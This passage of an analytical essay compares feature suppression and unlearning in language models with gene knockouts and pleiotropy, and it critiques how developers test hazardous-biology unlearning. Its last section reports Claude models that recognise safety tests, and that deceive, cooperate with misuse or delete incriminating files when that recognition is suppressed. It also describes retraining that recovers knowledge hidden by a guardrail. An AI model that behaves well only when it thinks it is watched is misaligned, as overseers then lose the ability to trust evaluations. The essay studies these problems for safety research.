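The experiment on feature 9163 resembles the test in mutants. Setting the feature to zero had already removed its contribution, yet pushing it to −20 still changed the answer. Geneticists would call this an off-target effect, though their standard may be too strict for features, because the push could have cancelled related information elsewhere in the activations. Either way, the loss of feature 9163 alone can't explain the change in the answer.

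### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also offset the loss of a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let later layers respond.

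For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, which should make the total effect at least as large. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18, which moves information between tokens, caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

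Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to other models, ordinary text and single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

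Part of the repair came from rescaling. Before calculating its scores, a model divides the final activation vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so dividing by the smaller length increases the contributions of the remaining components. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. If removing the head shortens the vector by about 2%, the remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the score falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

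A strong negative clamp would usually do the reverse. If an activation vector has length 100 and the clamp adds a vector of length 500 at a right angle, the total length is about 510. After the division, the original vector's contents shrink to about a fifth of their usual size. This would happen whatever the clamped direction represented, which could help explain why random directions sometimes work as well as chosen ones.

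### Counterweights that were already there

A model can appear to repair itself even when nothing has taken over the removed component's role. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the score of a word and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The 0.7 difference looks like repair. Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that behave this way.

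Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain much of what researchers have called self-repair. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing these neurons, they varied their activations along a scale:

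a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the activations for the two statements in a pair, and Δ is the difference between them. At λ = 1 the core neuron has its normal activation, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the activation for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct answer, and described it with a straight line:

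contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of a unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the unit's fixed response to the core. Suppose a unit has an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −3. In normal use it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the correct answer. At λ = 0 it contributes 1, which supports the correct answer. A researcher who saw only these two results might conclude that the unit had changed its behavior to compensate for the loss, even though its response to the core had stayed the same.

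Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 had a response clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with a negative γ, and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). A component that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would not produce such a line. They could also partly predict the size of γ from the weights alone, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

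The results are persuasive for this task but may not apply to self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false answers at a single position in the text, and they selected units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. The share of counterweights could differ greatly among other units. The straight line also stops fitting beyond λ = −1, so it can't predict the response to an extreme clamp. In their experiments, the change in vector length explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, although Rushing and Nanda had found that it played a larger role in theirs.

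For unlearning, compensation also means that suppressing a feature can change the contributions of later units that were not selected for removal. Farrell and colleagues did not measure those later responses, so their experiment can't show whether zeroing feature 9163 did nothing because later units compensated, because the same information was available elsewhere, or because the model wasn't using the feature.

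### Adapting and recomputing

An important limit of the comparison with genetic compensation is that a model with frozen weights can't adapt to an ablation. As an organism develops, its cells can respond to a mutation by changing which genes are active and maintaining the change. When a researcher ablates a feature, the model's later layers apply the same calculations to different inputs, and their outputs return to normal as soon as the ablation stops. In this respect, ablating a feature is closer to a temporary knockdown than to a knockout.

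Counterweights do resemble another kind of genetic compensation, in which one gene constantly limits the activity of another. In mice, the protein made by *Rpl22* normally limits a closely related gene, *Rpl22l1*. Without *Rpl22*, *Rpl22l1* becomes more active, and the mice still make proteins normally. In both cases, the limit was already in place before the intervention removed its source.

### Recovery after further training

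Further training can help a model adapt in a more lasting way because it changes the weights. Muhamed and colleagues tested whether such training could restore suppressed knowledge. They assumed that an outsider could retrain the model through a company's online service but could not remove the guardrail. They trained several versions of Gemma 2 2B on the WMDP-bio test questions for ten rounds and measured accuracy after each.

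| Version | Accuracy on hazardous biology during retraining |
|---|---|
| RMU, no guardrail | Rose quickly, eventually above the retrained original model |
| Original model, guardrail only when answering | Rose slowly |
| RMU, guardrail only when answering | Stayed near 25% |
| Original model, guardrail only during retraining | Fell to chance for about six rounds, then recovered |
| Original model, guardrail at both times | Stayed near chance until about the seventh round |

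In the two RMU results, the retrained model answered many of the questions correctly without the guardrail but stayed near chance with it. The guardrail was therefore hiding knowledge that the weights contained, so low accuracy measured with a guardrail in place can't show that the knowledge is gone.

The versions retrained with the guardrail active come closest to an organism that develops without a gene. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that these models recovered late because training could not reactivate the suppressed features and had to find new ways of processing the questions. That would fit the results, but they did not check it by examining the retrained models' internal computations. The guardrail may instead have only slowed learning. Using it during retraining also moderately reduced general accuracy in the later rounds.

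The experiment can't distinguish recovering old knowledge from learning it again, because the researchers retrained the models on the same questions they used to test them. Even a model that had forgotten the answers would improve. A better test would be to retrain the models on one set of facts and measure accuracy on unrelated facts that the method had also suppressed. If accuracy on the second set recovered, the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

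CRISP would be a natural candidate for this test because its changes are part of the weights and there is no guardrail to remove. Ashuach and colleagues did not report a retraining experiment. They caution that some of the knowledge may survive elsewhere in the model's activations, and they leave open whether CRISP resists deliberate attempts to extract it.

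## Measuring side effects on other capabilities

Suppressing features for hazardous biology may also damage a model's knowledge of vaccines or chemistry, or its ability to follow instructions. Whether researchers notice the damage depends on which tests they run, and a lower score can have several causes. Geneticists have the same two problems when one gene or variant appears to affect several traits. They distinguish three ways this can happen.

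### Three kinds of pleiotropy

Hackinger and Zeggini (2017), in *Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits*, describe biological, mediated and spurious pleiotropy.

In biological pleiotropy, a gene, or a stretch of DNA that regulates genes, directly affects more than one trait. *ASTN2* is a possible example. Its variants correlate with both osteoarthritis and migraine, perhaps because both diseases involve the perception of pain. The effects can go in opposite directions. One version of a variant in *TCF2* raises the risk of prostate cancer and lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes.

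In mediated pleiotropy, a variant affects one trait, and that trait affects another. Variants in the *FTO* region correlate with osteoarthritis because they increase body mass, which makes the disease more likely. When researchers adjust for the first trait, the association with the second disappears.

In spurious pleiotropy, the two traits share no genetic cause. Two neighbouring variants may each affect a different disease, while a third variant correlates with both variants and so appears to affect both diseases. This is a particular problem in the HLA region, which contains many immune genes in strong linkage disequilibrium. Geneticists have linked the region to a range of diseases, but it remains unclear how many of these diseases share a causal variant. Errors in the data can have a similar result. If doctors mistake some cases of one disease for another, variants that affect the first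 will seem to affect the second.

The distinction matters for treatment, as Woodward, Thorp and colleagues (2024) explain in *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders*. If one disorder causes another, a drug for the first will also change the second, but only in patients who have the first. If a gene affects both disorders directly, a drug that acts on the gene might help both or improve one and worsen the other.

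Geneticists often tell these cases apart with Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited variants as a natural experiment. If body mass causes osteoarthritis, variants that raise body mass should also raise the risk of osteoarthritis. The method assumes that the variants affect the second trait only through the first, so biological pleiotropy can produce misleading results.

### Three reasons for a lower score

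A feature that two capabilities share is the counterpart of pleiotropy in biology. For example, a feature for how viruses enter cells might help a model answer questions about making a virus more infectious and about designing a drug to block it. Researchers can look for a narrower feature, or suppress the shared one only in dangerous contexts, as Muhamed and colleagues did with their guardrail. If neither works, the developer has to decide how much useful ability to give up.

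A side effect is mediated if the second capability depends on the target knowledge itself. For example, removing a model's knowledge of which mutations help a virus spread also removes its ability to assess whether a newly sequenced strain is worrying. Choosing different features wouldn't help, because any method that removed the knowledge would cause the same loss. The developer can only narrow the target or accept the loss.

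Researchers can test whether a loss is mediated by putting the missing facts in the prompt. If the model then judges the strain correctly, it can still reason from those facts, and the loss was probably mediated. Researchers can also compare unlearning methods that work in different ways. A loss that appears with all of them, and grows with the amount of target knowledge removed, is more likely to be mediated than one that appears with only one method.

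A test can show a side effect that isn't real. Suppose clamping leaves a model's knowledge of chemistry intact but makes it omit the answer letter on 10% of questions. A marking program that counts missing letters as wrong would lower its score from 60% to 54%. The remedy is to correct the marking rather than choose different features. Similarly, if a chemistry test includes questions about toxins or pathogens, a lower score on those questions would be part of the intended loss, not a side effect.

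Researchers can also wrongly attribute a side effect to features that are only correlated with its cause. If they suppress 20 features together and chemistry scores fall, a single feature may be responsible, while the other 19 just fire on the same texts. Restoring the features one at a time can show which one caused the drop, although redundant features may hide each other's effects.

### How many traits a knockout changes

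The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium provides some of the most systematic evidence on how many traits a single gene affects. Its laboratories disable one mouse gene at a time and give each knockout a standard set of tests. *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome* (Powell, Simon and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3,268 knockouts. Of these, 11.3% differed from normal mice on no measure, 19.3% on one and 69.4% on more than one, though most genes affected only a few traits.

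These percentages depend on the tests as well as the genes. The laboratories recorded an average of 153 measurements per mouse (Muñoz-Fuentes, Haselimashhadi and colleagues, 2021, *Pleiotropy data resource as a primer for investigating co-morbidities/multi-morbidities*). If a gene affected five of 150 possible measurements, a laboratory that made ten of the 150, chosen at random, would have a 70% chance of missing all five effects. With 75 measurements, the chance would be 3%.

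Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues therefore count a gene as having no detectable effect only if its knockout has gone through at least 13 procedures, each of which can include several measurements. Of the 5,146 genes that met this condition, 457 (about 9%) had no detectable effect.

The threshold for counting a difference also matters. The consortium requires a p-value below 0.0001. With 153 independent measurements, a knockout no different from normal mice would still show at least one difference about 1.5% of the time. With a threshold of 0.01, it would do so 79% of the time.

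The strict threshold can miss real effects because the laboratories generally examine only seven males and seven females of each knockout. Even if these were compared with a very large group of normal mice, a true difference of one standard deviation would pass the threshold slightly less than half the time. Some knockouts with no recorded effect probably have effects too small for the study to detect.

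Percentages like this also need a clear denominator. Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues state that 4,862 of 7,590 genes, or 77%, affected two or more traits, but 4,862 is 64% of 7,590. The 77% fits a denominator of 6,353, the number of genes that affected at least one trait, so it leaves out every gene with no recorded effect.

Grouping the traits differently can also change the count. The consortium's classification places "abnormal leukocyte physiology" under both the blood system and the immune system. Because of such overlaps, 139 genes that affected a single trait counted as affecting two or three bodily systems. Benchmarks for language models overlap similarly. MMLU has separate subjects for virology, medical genetics and college biology, but damage to one feature could lower all three scores.

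Some knockouts have effects too severe to count this way. In a larger set of 5,252 knockouts, Powell and colleagues found that 1,372 killed all the mice before weaning. A gene that a mouse can't live without arguably has the widest effects, but researchers can't measure the adult traits of a mouse that died young. A clamp strong enough to make a model write gibberish creates the same difficulty. Every score falls, so researchers can't tell from the pattern of scores what the feature normally does.

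### The side effects of losing *CCR5*

Side effects can be hard to establish even when the main effect is clear, as with the gene *CCR5*. It codes for a receptor that HIV-1 uses to enter immune cells. About 10% of copies in Europeans have a 32-letter deletion, known as Δ32, and don't produce a working receptor. Roughly 1% of Europeans have two such copies. Béziat and Casanova (2026), in *Monogenic disorders of immunity*, describe these people's resistance to HIV-1 as high, if not complete.

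In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, twin girls whose *CCR5* gene he had edited when they were embryos to protect them from HIV. Critics objected that the experiment exposed the girls to unknown risks for an uncertain benefit.

The best-supported risk of lacking *CCR5* involves West Nile virus. Béziat and Casanova cite two studies suggesting that people without the gene are more likely to become ill from the virus. They give the odds ratio as 5.9 in the text of their review and 5 in its table. In mice without the gene, infection always causes fatal brain inflammation.

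People without *CCR5* otherwise seem normal, so the risk would go unnoticed in anyone who never encountered the virus. Similarly, suppressing a feature may not affect results on a benchmark whose questions never require that feature.

Evidence for other infections is less consistent. *CCR5 as a Therapeutic Target in HIV Disease* (Iqbal, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one study of the 2009 pandemic, 17.4% of Δ32 carriers died of influenza, compared with 4.7% of people without the deletion. Several other studies found no such association.

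*CCR5-∆32 is deleterious in the homozygous state in humans* (Wei and Nielsen, 2019) reported a much broader harm. In UK Biobank, people with two copies of the deletion appeared to have a 21% higher mortality rate. There also seemed to be fewer of them than expected. If a fraction q of all copies of a gene carry a deletion, and people inherit their two copies independently, about q² of people should have the deletion in both copies. With q = 0.1, that would be 1%, or 4,000 people in a study of 400,000. If researchers found only 3,000, they might conclude that the other 1,000 had died before they could join.

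The shortage turned out to be a measurement error. Wei and Nielsen had identified the deletion through a marker that usually accompanies it, so they missed many people with two copies. Other researchers could not reproduce the result in UK Biobank. Maier and Akbari, working with Nielsen's group, compared the marker with sequencing data and attributed the apparent shortage to technical artefacts.

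Wei and Nielsen retracted the study in October 2019. According to Live Science's *Widely Publicized Study on CRISPR Babies' Gene Mutation Now Retracted for Errors*, they accepted in the retraction note that the undercount invalidated the main conclusion. They also acknowledged neglecting tests that could have verified their results.

The retraction removes the evidence for higher mortality, but it doesn't show that losing *CCR5* is harmless. The evidence on West Nile virus came from other studies. In September 2026, Iqbal and colleagues still presented the retracted figure as the most striking disadvantage of losing the gene, without mentioning the retraction.

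Li and Shen (2019), in *Pleiotropy Complicates Human Gene Editing*, searched for side effects of the deletion across 131 diseases, using results from 361,194 people. The deletion was associated with a higher risk of 93 diseases and a lower risk of 38, but most of these associations were not statistically significant. From the overall pattern, they estimated that the deletion raises the risk of about 23% of the diseases and lowers the risk of almost none.

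This analysis needs similar caution. It appeared before the retraction, cites the retracted study and uses the same UK Biobank cohort. Li and Shen didn't use the faulty marker, but their data on the deletion were inferred statistically from other variants. For simplicity, they also treated the diseases as independent when testing whether harmful effects outnumbered protective ones, although three of the seven diseases with the clearest associations were overlapping categories of heart disease.

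Two of those seven, rheumatoid arthritis and Still disease, showed apparently protective effects, the opposite of the effect on the heart disease. That fits poorly with an estimate of almost no protective effects. The average harmful effect was also only about one standard error, too small to identify which diseases it applied to.

Another limitation is that the analysis assumes each copy of the deletion has the same effect. If 10% of gene copies carry the deletion, people with one copy outnumber people with two by about 18 to 1. The results therefore mostly describe people who still have a working copy of *CCR5* and may not apply to people who have none.

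### Distant subjects and close neighbours

The choice of tests can similarly hide side effects in language models. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, checks the same four MMLU subjects as Farrell and colleagues: US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. None is related to biology, so SAEBench would also miss damage to knowledge of harmless biology.

This gap matters more because the scoring rule gives the best score to the setting with the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology, among those that keep more than 99% accuracy on the four subjects. A setting that removes most of biology could pass this check and score better than one that removes only hazardous knowledge.

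Using all 57 MMLU subjects would not necessarily solve the problem. If an intervention lowered accuracy by 20 points in the high-school and college biology subjects and did nothing else, the average across subjects would fall by only 0.7 points, and the intervention would still pass a 99% threshold.

The choice of test questions can greatly affect which side effects are found. When Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP and RMU in Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods looked fairly similar on general questions, and only the questions on ordinary biology showed that RMU had done much more damage.

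SAEBench also includes two tests of closely related concepts, though neither involves hazardous biology. In RAVEL, researchers try to change one fact a model gives about something without changing other facts about it. For example, they copy selected feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

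The second test, targeted probe perturbation, uses simple classifiers for related categories, such as accountants, architects and dentists. The researchers zero the features most relevant to one category and calculate

score = average fall in accuracy for the targeted category − average fall for the others

If accuracy falls by 30 points for accountants and by an average of 2 points for the other professions, the score is 28. Falls of 48 and 20 points would give the same score despite a much larger loss of accuracy for the other professions, so the two falls are more informative than their difference. The test measures the accuracy of classifiers on the SAE's output, and the model's own answers could change by a different amount.

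Gemma 2 SAEs with larger dictionaries did worse on this test. Hatua and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries made unlearning more selective in three of their four models. The studies used different models, interventions and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a larger dictionary will protect related knowledge.

### Interference in image models

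Image-model researchers have tested closely related concepts more thoroughly, partly because objects and styles are easy to combine. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried to remove specific combinations, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while preserving the model's ability to draw dogs in other styles and other objects as cartoons.

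They compared their method, SAEParate, with SAeUron and SAEmnesia (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, *SAEmnesia*, 2026). SAEmnesia uses labelled examples to assign each concept to a single feature. Cassano and colleagues argue that spreading concepts over many overlapping features makes side effects on related concepts more likely.

| Method | Target combination removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated combinations kept |
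|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

SAeUron had looked much safer in a test of removing whole styles or whole objects. When it removed a style, the model kept 99.1% of its accuracy on other styles and 99.4% on objects. When it removed an object, both figures were above 95%. The severe interference appeared only when the researchers removed a combination of style and object, then tested other combinations that shared its style or object.

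SAEmnesia's results suggest that giving each concept its own feature is not enough to remove a combination of concepts selectively. That requires either a feature for the combination or a way to suppress two features only when they occur together. Otherwise, removing cartoon dogs may also remove other dogs, other cartoons or both. Hazardous biology could pose a similar problem if the danger lies in combining a harmless fact about a pathogen with a harmless laboratory technique.

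The comparison favours SAEParate to some extent. Kim and colleagues trained its SAE with labels for the combinations and penalised it more heavily for confusing combinations that shared an object or a style. They also had to adapt SAEmnesia, which Cassano and colleagues had not designed for this task. They applied all the SAEs at the layer that SAeUron normally uses for objects, although SAeUron uses a different layer for styles.

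SAEParate's success shows that an SAE can learn to separate close neighbours if its designers know which ones matter. A language model developer would have to list the harmless knowledge to protect before training the SAE. The method might work less well for neighbours left off the list.

Side effects can also accumulate. When Kim and colleagues removed five objects one after another, SAeUron's ability to preserve the remaining concepts collapsed, but SAEParate's did not. A developer who suppresses features for several hazards should therefore test the combined intervention, even if each part looked safe alone.

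### Losses from amplifying refusal

Amplifying features can also have side effects on capabilities that seem unrelated to them. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The model became better at resisting attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, but its scores fell on several general benchmarks, including on harmless questions with no apparent connection to refusal.

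The losses may reflect biological pleiotropy, meaning that the same features contribute to both refusal and general ability. Alternatively, strong amplification may have pushed the model's activations outside their normal range and disrupted its performance on any task. Amplifying random features by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations. If this caused similar losses, the damage would have little to do with refusal.

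Later results suggest that findings about one refusal feature may not apply to others. Khan and colleagues found that nearly half of the features they tested in one layer barely raised refusals. Pushing a refusal feature in the opposite direction can also lower general accuracy, as the Refusal Clamp of Khoriaty and colleagues did even though it applied only when biology features fired.

Phi-3 Mini is also old and small by current standards, so the size of its losses may not be typical. The result is still a good reason to include ordinary, harmless tasks when testing a safety intervention. A model that refuses more often because it has become less capable may look safer on a test with only harmful requests.

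### A worked example of specificity

Researchers can summarise these effects with Spence and colleagues' measure of specificity for genes, which is the target's share of the total squared effect. The tests first need a common scale, because a 10-point fall means more on a test where the model started near chance. One option is the percentage of above-chance accuracy lost. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 65% to 53%, the model has lost 12 of its 40 points above chance, so the effect is 30%.

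Suppose researchers test two sets of features and find these effects:

| | Hazardous biology (target) | Harmless biology | Chemistry | General knowledge | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 30 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Set B | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0.59 |

For set A, the calculation is

30² / (30² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = 900 / 909 = 0.99

and for set B it is

40² / (40² + 25² + 20² + 10²) = 1,600 / 2,725 = 0.59

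Set B removes more of the target, but set A is much more specific.

Leaving out a test can hide this difference. If we leave out the harmless biology test, set B's specificity rises to 1,600 / 2,100 = 0.76. If we also leave out the chemistry test, it rises to 1,600 / 1,700 = 0.94. A researcher who tested only general knowledge might conclude that both sets were highly specific.

Adding tests can instead make specificity look too low. If the researchers split harmless biology into three tests and set B scored 25 on each, its specificity would fall to 0.40 even though the model had not changed. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the squared effects of closely related tests before adding them to the total. Developers could also give more weight to the abilities that matter most to their users.

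Squaring the effects prevents gains and losses from cancelling. If an intervention raised one score by 10 and lowered another by 10, the average change would be zero, but both changes would count towards the total squared effect. Similarly, the genetic correlation between two diseases can be near zero even if they share many variants, because some variants raise the risk of both and others raise the risk of one and lower the risk of the other.

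Because the effects are squared, measurement error always adds to the total. Suppose the researchers test set A on 20 more subjects that it doesn't affect, and the typical error in each is 5. These errors add about 20 × 25 = 500 to the denominator, which lowers the specificity from 0.99 to 0.64. Subtracting the expected squared error from each squared effect corrects this on average.

Specificity also doesn't measure how much knowledge was removed. A set with effects of 3 on the target and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 elsewhere would have the same specificity as set A but would barely change the model. Specificity can vary with clamp strength too, so the fairest way to compare methods is to adjust each one until they all remove the same amount of target knowledge.

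### A set of tests for unlearning

A useful set of tests starts close to the target and moves outwards. For hazardous biology, it could look like this:

| Test | Examples | Side effects it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Closest harmless knowledge | Vaccines, antiviral drugs, laboratory safety | Loss of facts and features that the target also uses |
| The wider field | Genetics, ecology, medicine | Suppression of biology in general |
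| Shared skills | Chemistry, statistics, planning a harmless experiment | Loss of skills that dangerous tasks also require |
| Distant subjects | History, geography, law | Broad damage to the model's knowledge |
| General behaviour | Fluent writing, following instructions, answering harmless requests | Disruption that multiple-choice tests can miss |

The most important tests cover the capabilities closest to the one being removed, and they are also the hardest to write. One approach is to pair each hazardous question with a harmless one about the same organism or technique. Experts would need to check that the harmless questions don't require the target knowledge, because removing that knowledge would unavoidably lower scores on any that do.

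Each subject needs tests in more than one format. A feature's effect can change with the context, so a model that still passes a multiple-choice test on vaccines may no longer explain them correctly in free-form answers. Harmless requests that use alarming vocabulary, such as a nurse's question about anthrax symptoms, are especially useful tests because they are likely to activate the suppressed features.

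The tests also need enough questions. Suppose an intervention turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3 percentage points. Detecting that loss 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 600 questions. With 100 questions, finding no significant side effects would be weak evidence that the intervention is safe.

Researchers can check for spurious results by suppressing matched random features, which shows how much damage any intervention of that size would do. They can also count missing or unreadable answers separately from wrong ones and read a sample of the model's responses. The *CCR5* study went wrong because certain people were missing from its data, and an unlearning test can go wrong in the same way if the marking program mishandles missing answers.

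Researchers should choose the tests before they see the results. As with feature scores, they should report side effects only on questions they did not use to select the features or the clamp strength. Reporting every score separately lets a hospital or a biology teacher judge a loss that an average would hide.

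## Feature suppression in developers' own safety studies

AI developers also suppress features in their own models, usually to see how a model would behave without them. Anthropic has done this with its Claude models to check whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. OpenAI has steered features to study why training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely. Both companies first looked for features whose activity had changed during training, so they also had to separate the features that caused the behaviour from those that merely changed at the same time.

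### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation where it could get away with bad behaviour, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the tests run before release, describes an attempt to measure this. In one set of 100 scenarios, the model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that it was being tested.

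To choose features, the researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer. They compared the finished model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. On the 100 scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first and one for machine-generated text ranked ninth. Features for fictional content and for discussions of AI safety ranked in the top ten on other tests.

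The top ten for the 100 scenarios also included features for refusals and cautious language (second), fragments of words (third) and colons in a data format (sixth). A high rank therefore showed only that training had changed how a feature responded to these texts. The researchers read the features' labels to pick out the four related to testing. As a precaution, they measured activations only on the prompts for this set, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

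They then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. These were the four features, six more SAE features found by less systematic methods, and four contrast vectors. A contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The researchers applied the steering at every token, adjusted its strength by hand and excluded garbled answers.

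Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also caused misbehaviour, in at most 8% or 9% of scenarios, and suppressing others caused none. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios with nothing suppressed.

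In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression led to misbehaviour in one or a few cases, compared with none before. If three scenarios changed, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all three would get worse by chance one time in eight. In a test involving financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

Anthropic also checked whether the four features mattered without any intervention. The researchers generated ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios using the earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence that the features play some part in the model's normal behaviour.

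### Later Claude models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training data that it suspected of encouraging the model to recognize tests, then repeated the experiment. This time the researchers listed the SAE features that best separated pairs of datasets, such as transcripts in which a model was aware of being tested and transcripts in which it wasn't. They again chose the final features by hand.

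The random controls gave weaker evidence than before that the effects were specific to the chosen directions. In automated audits, where another AI system leads the model through long invented situations, suppressing the chosen directions modestly increased misbehaviour, and suppressing random features increased it too, though less. In tests of deception and flattery, suppressing some random features changed the scores as much as suppressing the chosen directions did, and suppressing some of the chosen directions improved the model's behaviour. Anthropic concluded that part of the effect in the audits probably came from steering itself.

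For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only contrast vectors. It built its random controls the same way, from pairs of similar sentences about neutral subjects, such as a train arriving or leaving. It used the same kind of control with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The table compares results from the automated audits.

| Model | Directions suppressed | Change in misbehaviour | Random controls |
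|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | SAE features and contrast vectors | Several kinds increased with at least two directions | Well below the strongest effects |
| Opus 4.5 | SAE features and contrast vectors | Modest increase | Similar but weaker increase |
| Opus 4.6 | Four contrast vectors | Moderate increase with one vector | Much smaller effect |
| Mythos Preview | Three contrast vectors | Moderate increase with all three | Small or not significant |

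Suppression mainly made Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cooperate more with people trying to misuse them. It had little effect on power-seeking in Mythos Preview, where average deception scores rose slightly but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

Suppressing test recognition may have increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of Anthropic's document, reports this result and that Anthropic had not fully resolved it before release. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 significantly more often mentioned being tested than earlier models did, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

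Suppression also doesn't remove test recognition completely. In a blackmail scenario, Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for unspoken recognition using a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Suppressing one contrast vector almost eliminated the model's remarks about testing, but the tool's descriptions still showed signs of recognition in a fairly high share of transcripts. A model that behaves well under suppression may therefore still recognise the test.

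### What else suppression could disturb

The increase in misbehaviour has two main explanations. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, and suppression may remove that recognition. Or the suppressed direction may also carry something else that restrains the model, such as caution or suspicion. In genetic terms, the first would be mediated pleiotropy and the second biological pleiotropy.

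The second explanation is plausible for several of these directions. The "fake or suspicious content" feature in Sonnet 4.5 also promotes the word "fraud". Suppressing this feature could make the model less likely to detect wrongdoing within a scenario, whether or not it recognises the scenario as a test.

The only vector with a clear effect in Opus 4.6 has a similar problem. It came from the contrast between an AI being tested through a simulated conversation and an AI talking with a user. Suppressing it therefore pushes the model towards ordinary conversation, which might make it more accommodating. In an example from Sonnet 4.5 with the same contrast suppressed, the model replied that it would be happy to help and then deleted incriminating files. Comparing this vector with one about trains can't rule out such an effect, because the train vector has nothing to do with talking to users.

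Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might combine test recognition with good behaviour, but considers this less likely because the prompts used to make the contrast vectors don't mention right or wrong. That argument is weaker for one of the Mythos Preview vectors, which came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching.

Another possibility is that suppression damaged the model's reasoning in general. In the file-deletion example, the model didn't discuss whether to delete the files, though it normally would have, even when misbehaving. In Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, suppressing test recognition did not significantly change accuracy on questions about practical biology. This makes broad damage less likely, but multiple-choice biology questions may not reveal a loss of ethical deliberation.

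Some further experiments could help separate the two main explanations:

| Experiment | If suppression removes test recognition | If it disturbs another restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the direction on tasks where the model shows no sign of recognising a test | Little change | Misbehaviour increases |
| Tell the suppressed model, in different words, that it is in a test | Misbehaviour falls | Misbehaviour continues |
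| Use a model trained to behave the same way in tests and in real use | Little change | Misbehaviour increases |

None of these would be decisive alone. For example, suppression might stop the model from using the new statement that it is in a test. But the case would be much stronger if all three gave the same result.

Anthropic already has some of the data for the first experiment. In its audits of Mythos Preview, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of test recognition and 7.6% showed clear signs. Anthropic could check whether suppression increases misbehaviour mainly in scenarios where the model recognised the test. Sorting the scenarios would be difficult, though, because the two methods used to detect recognition agreed only weakly.

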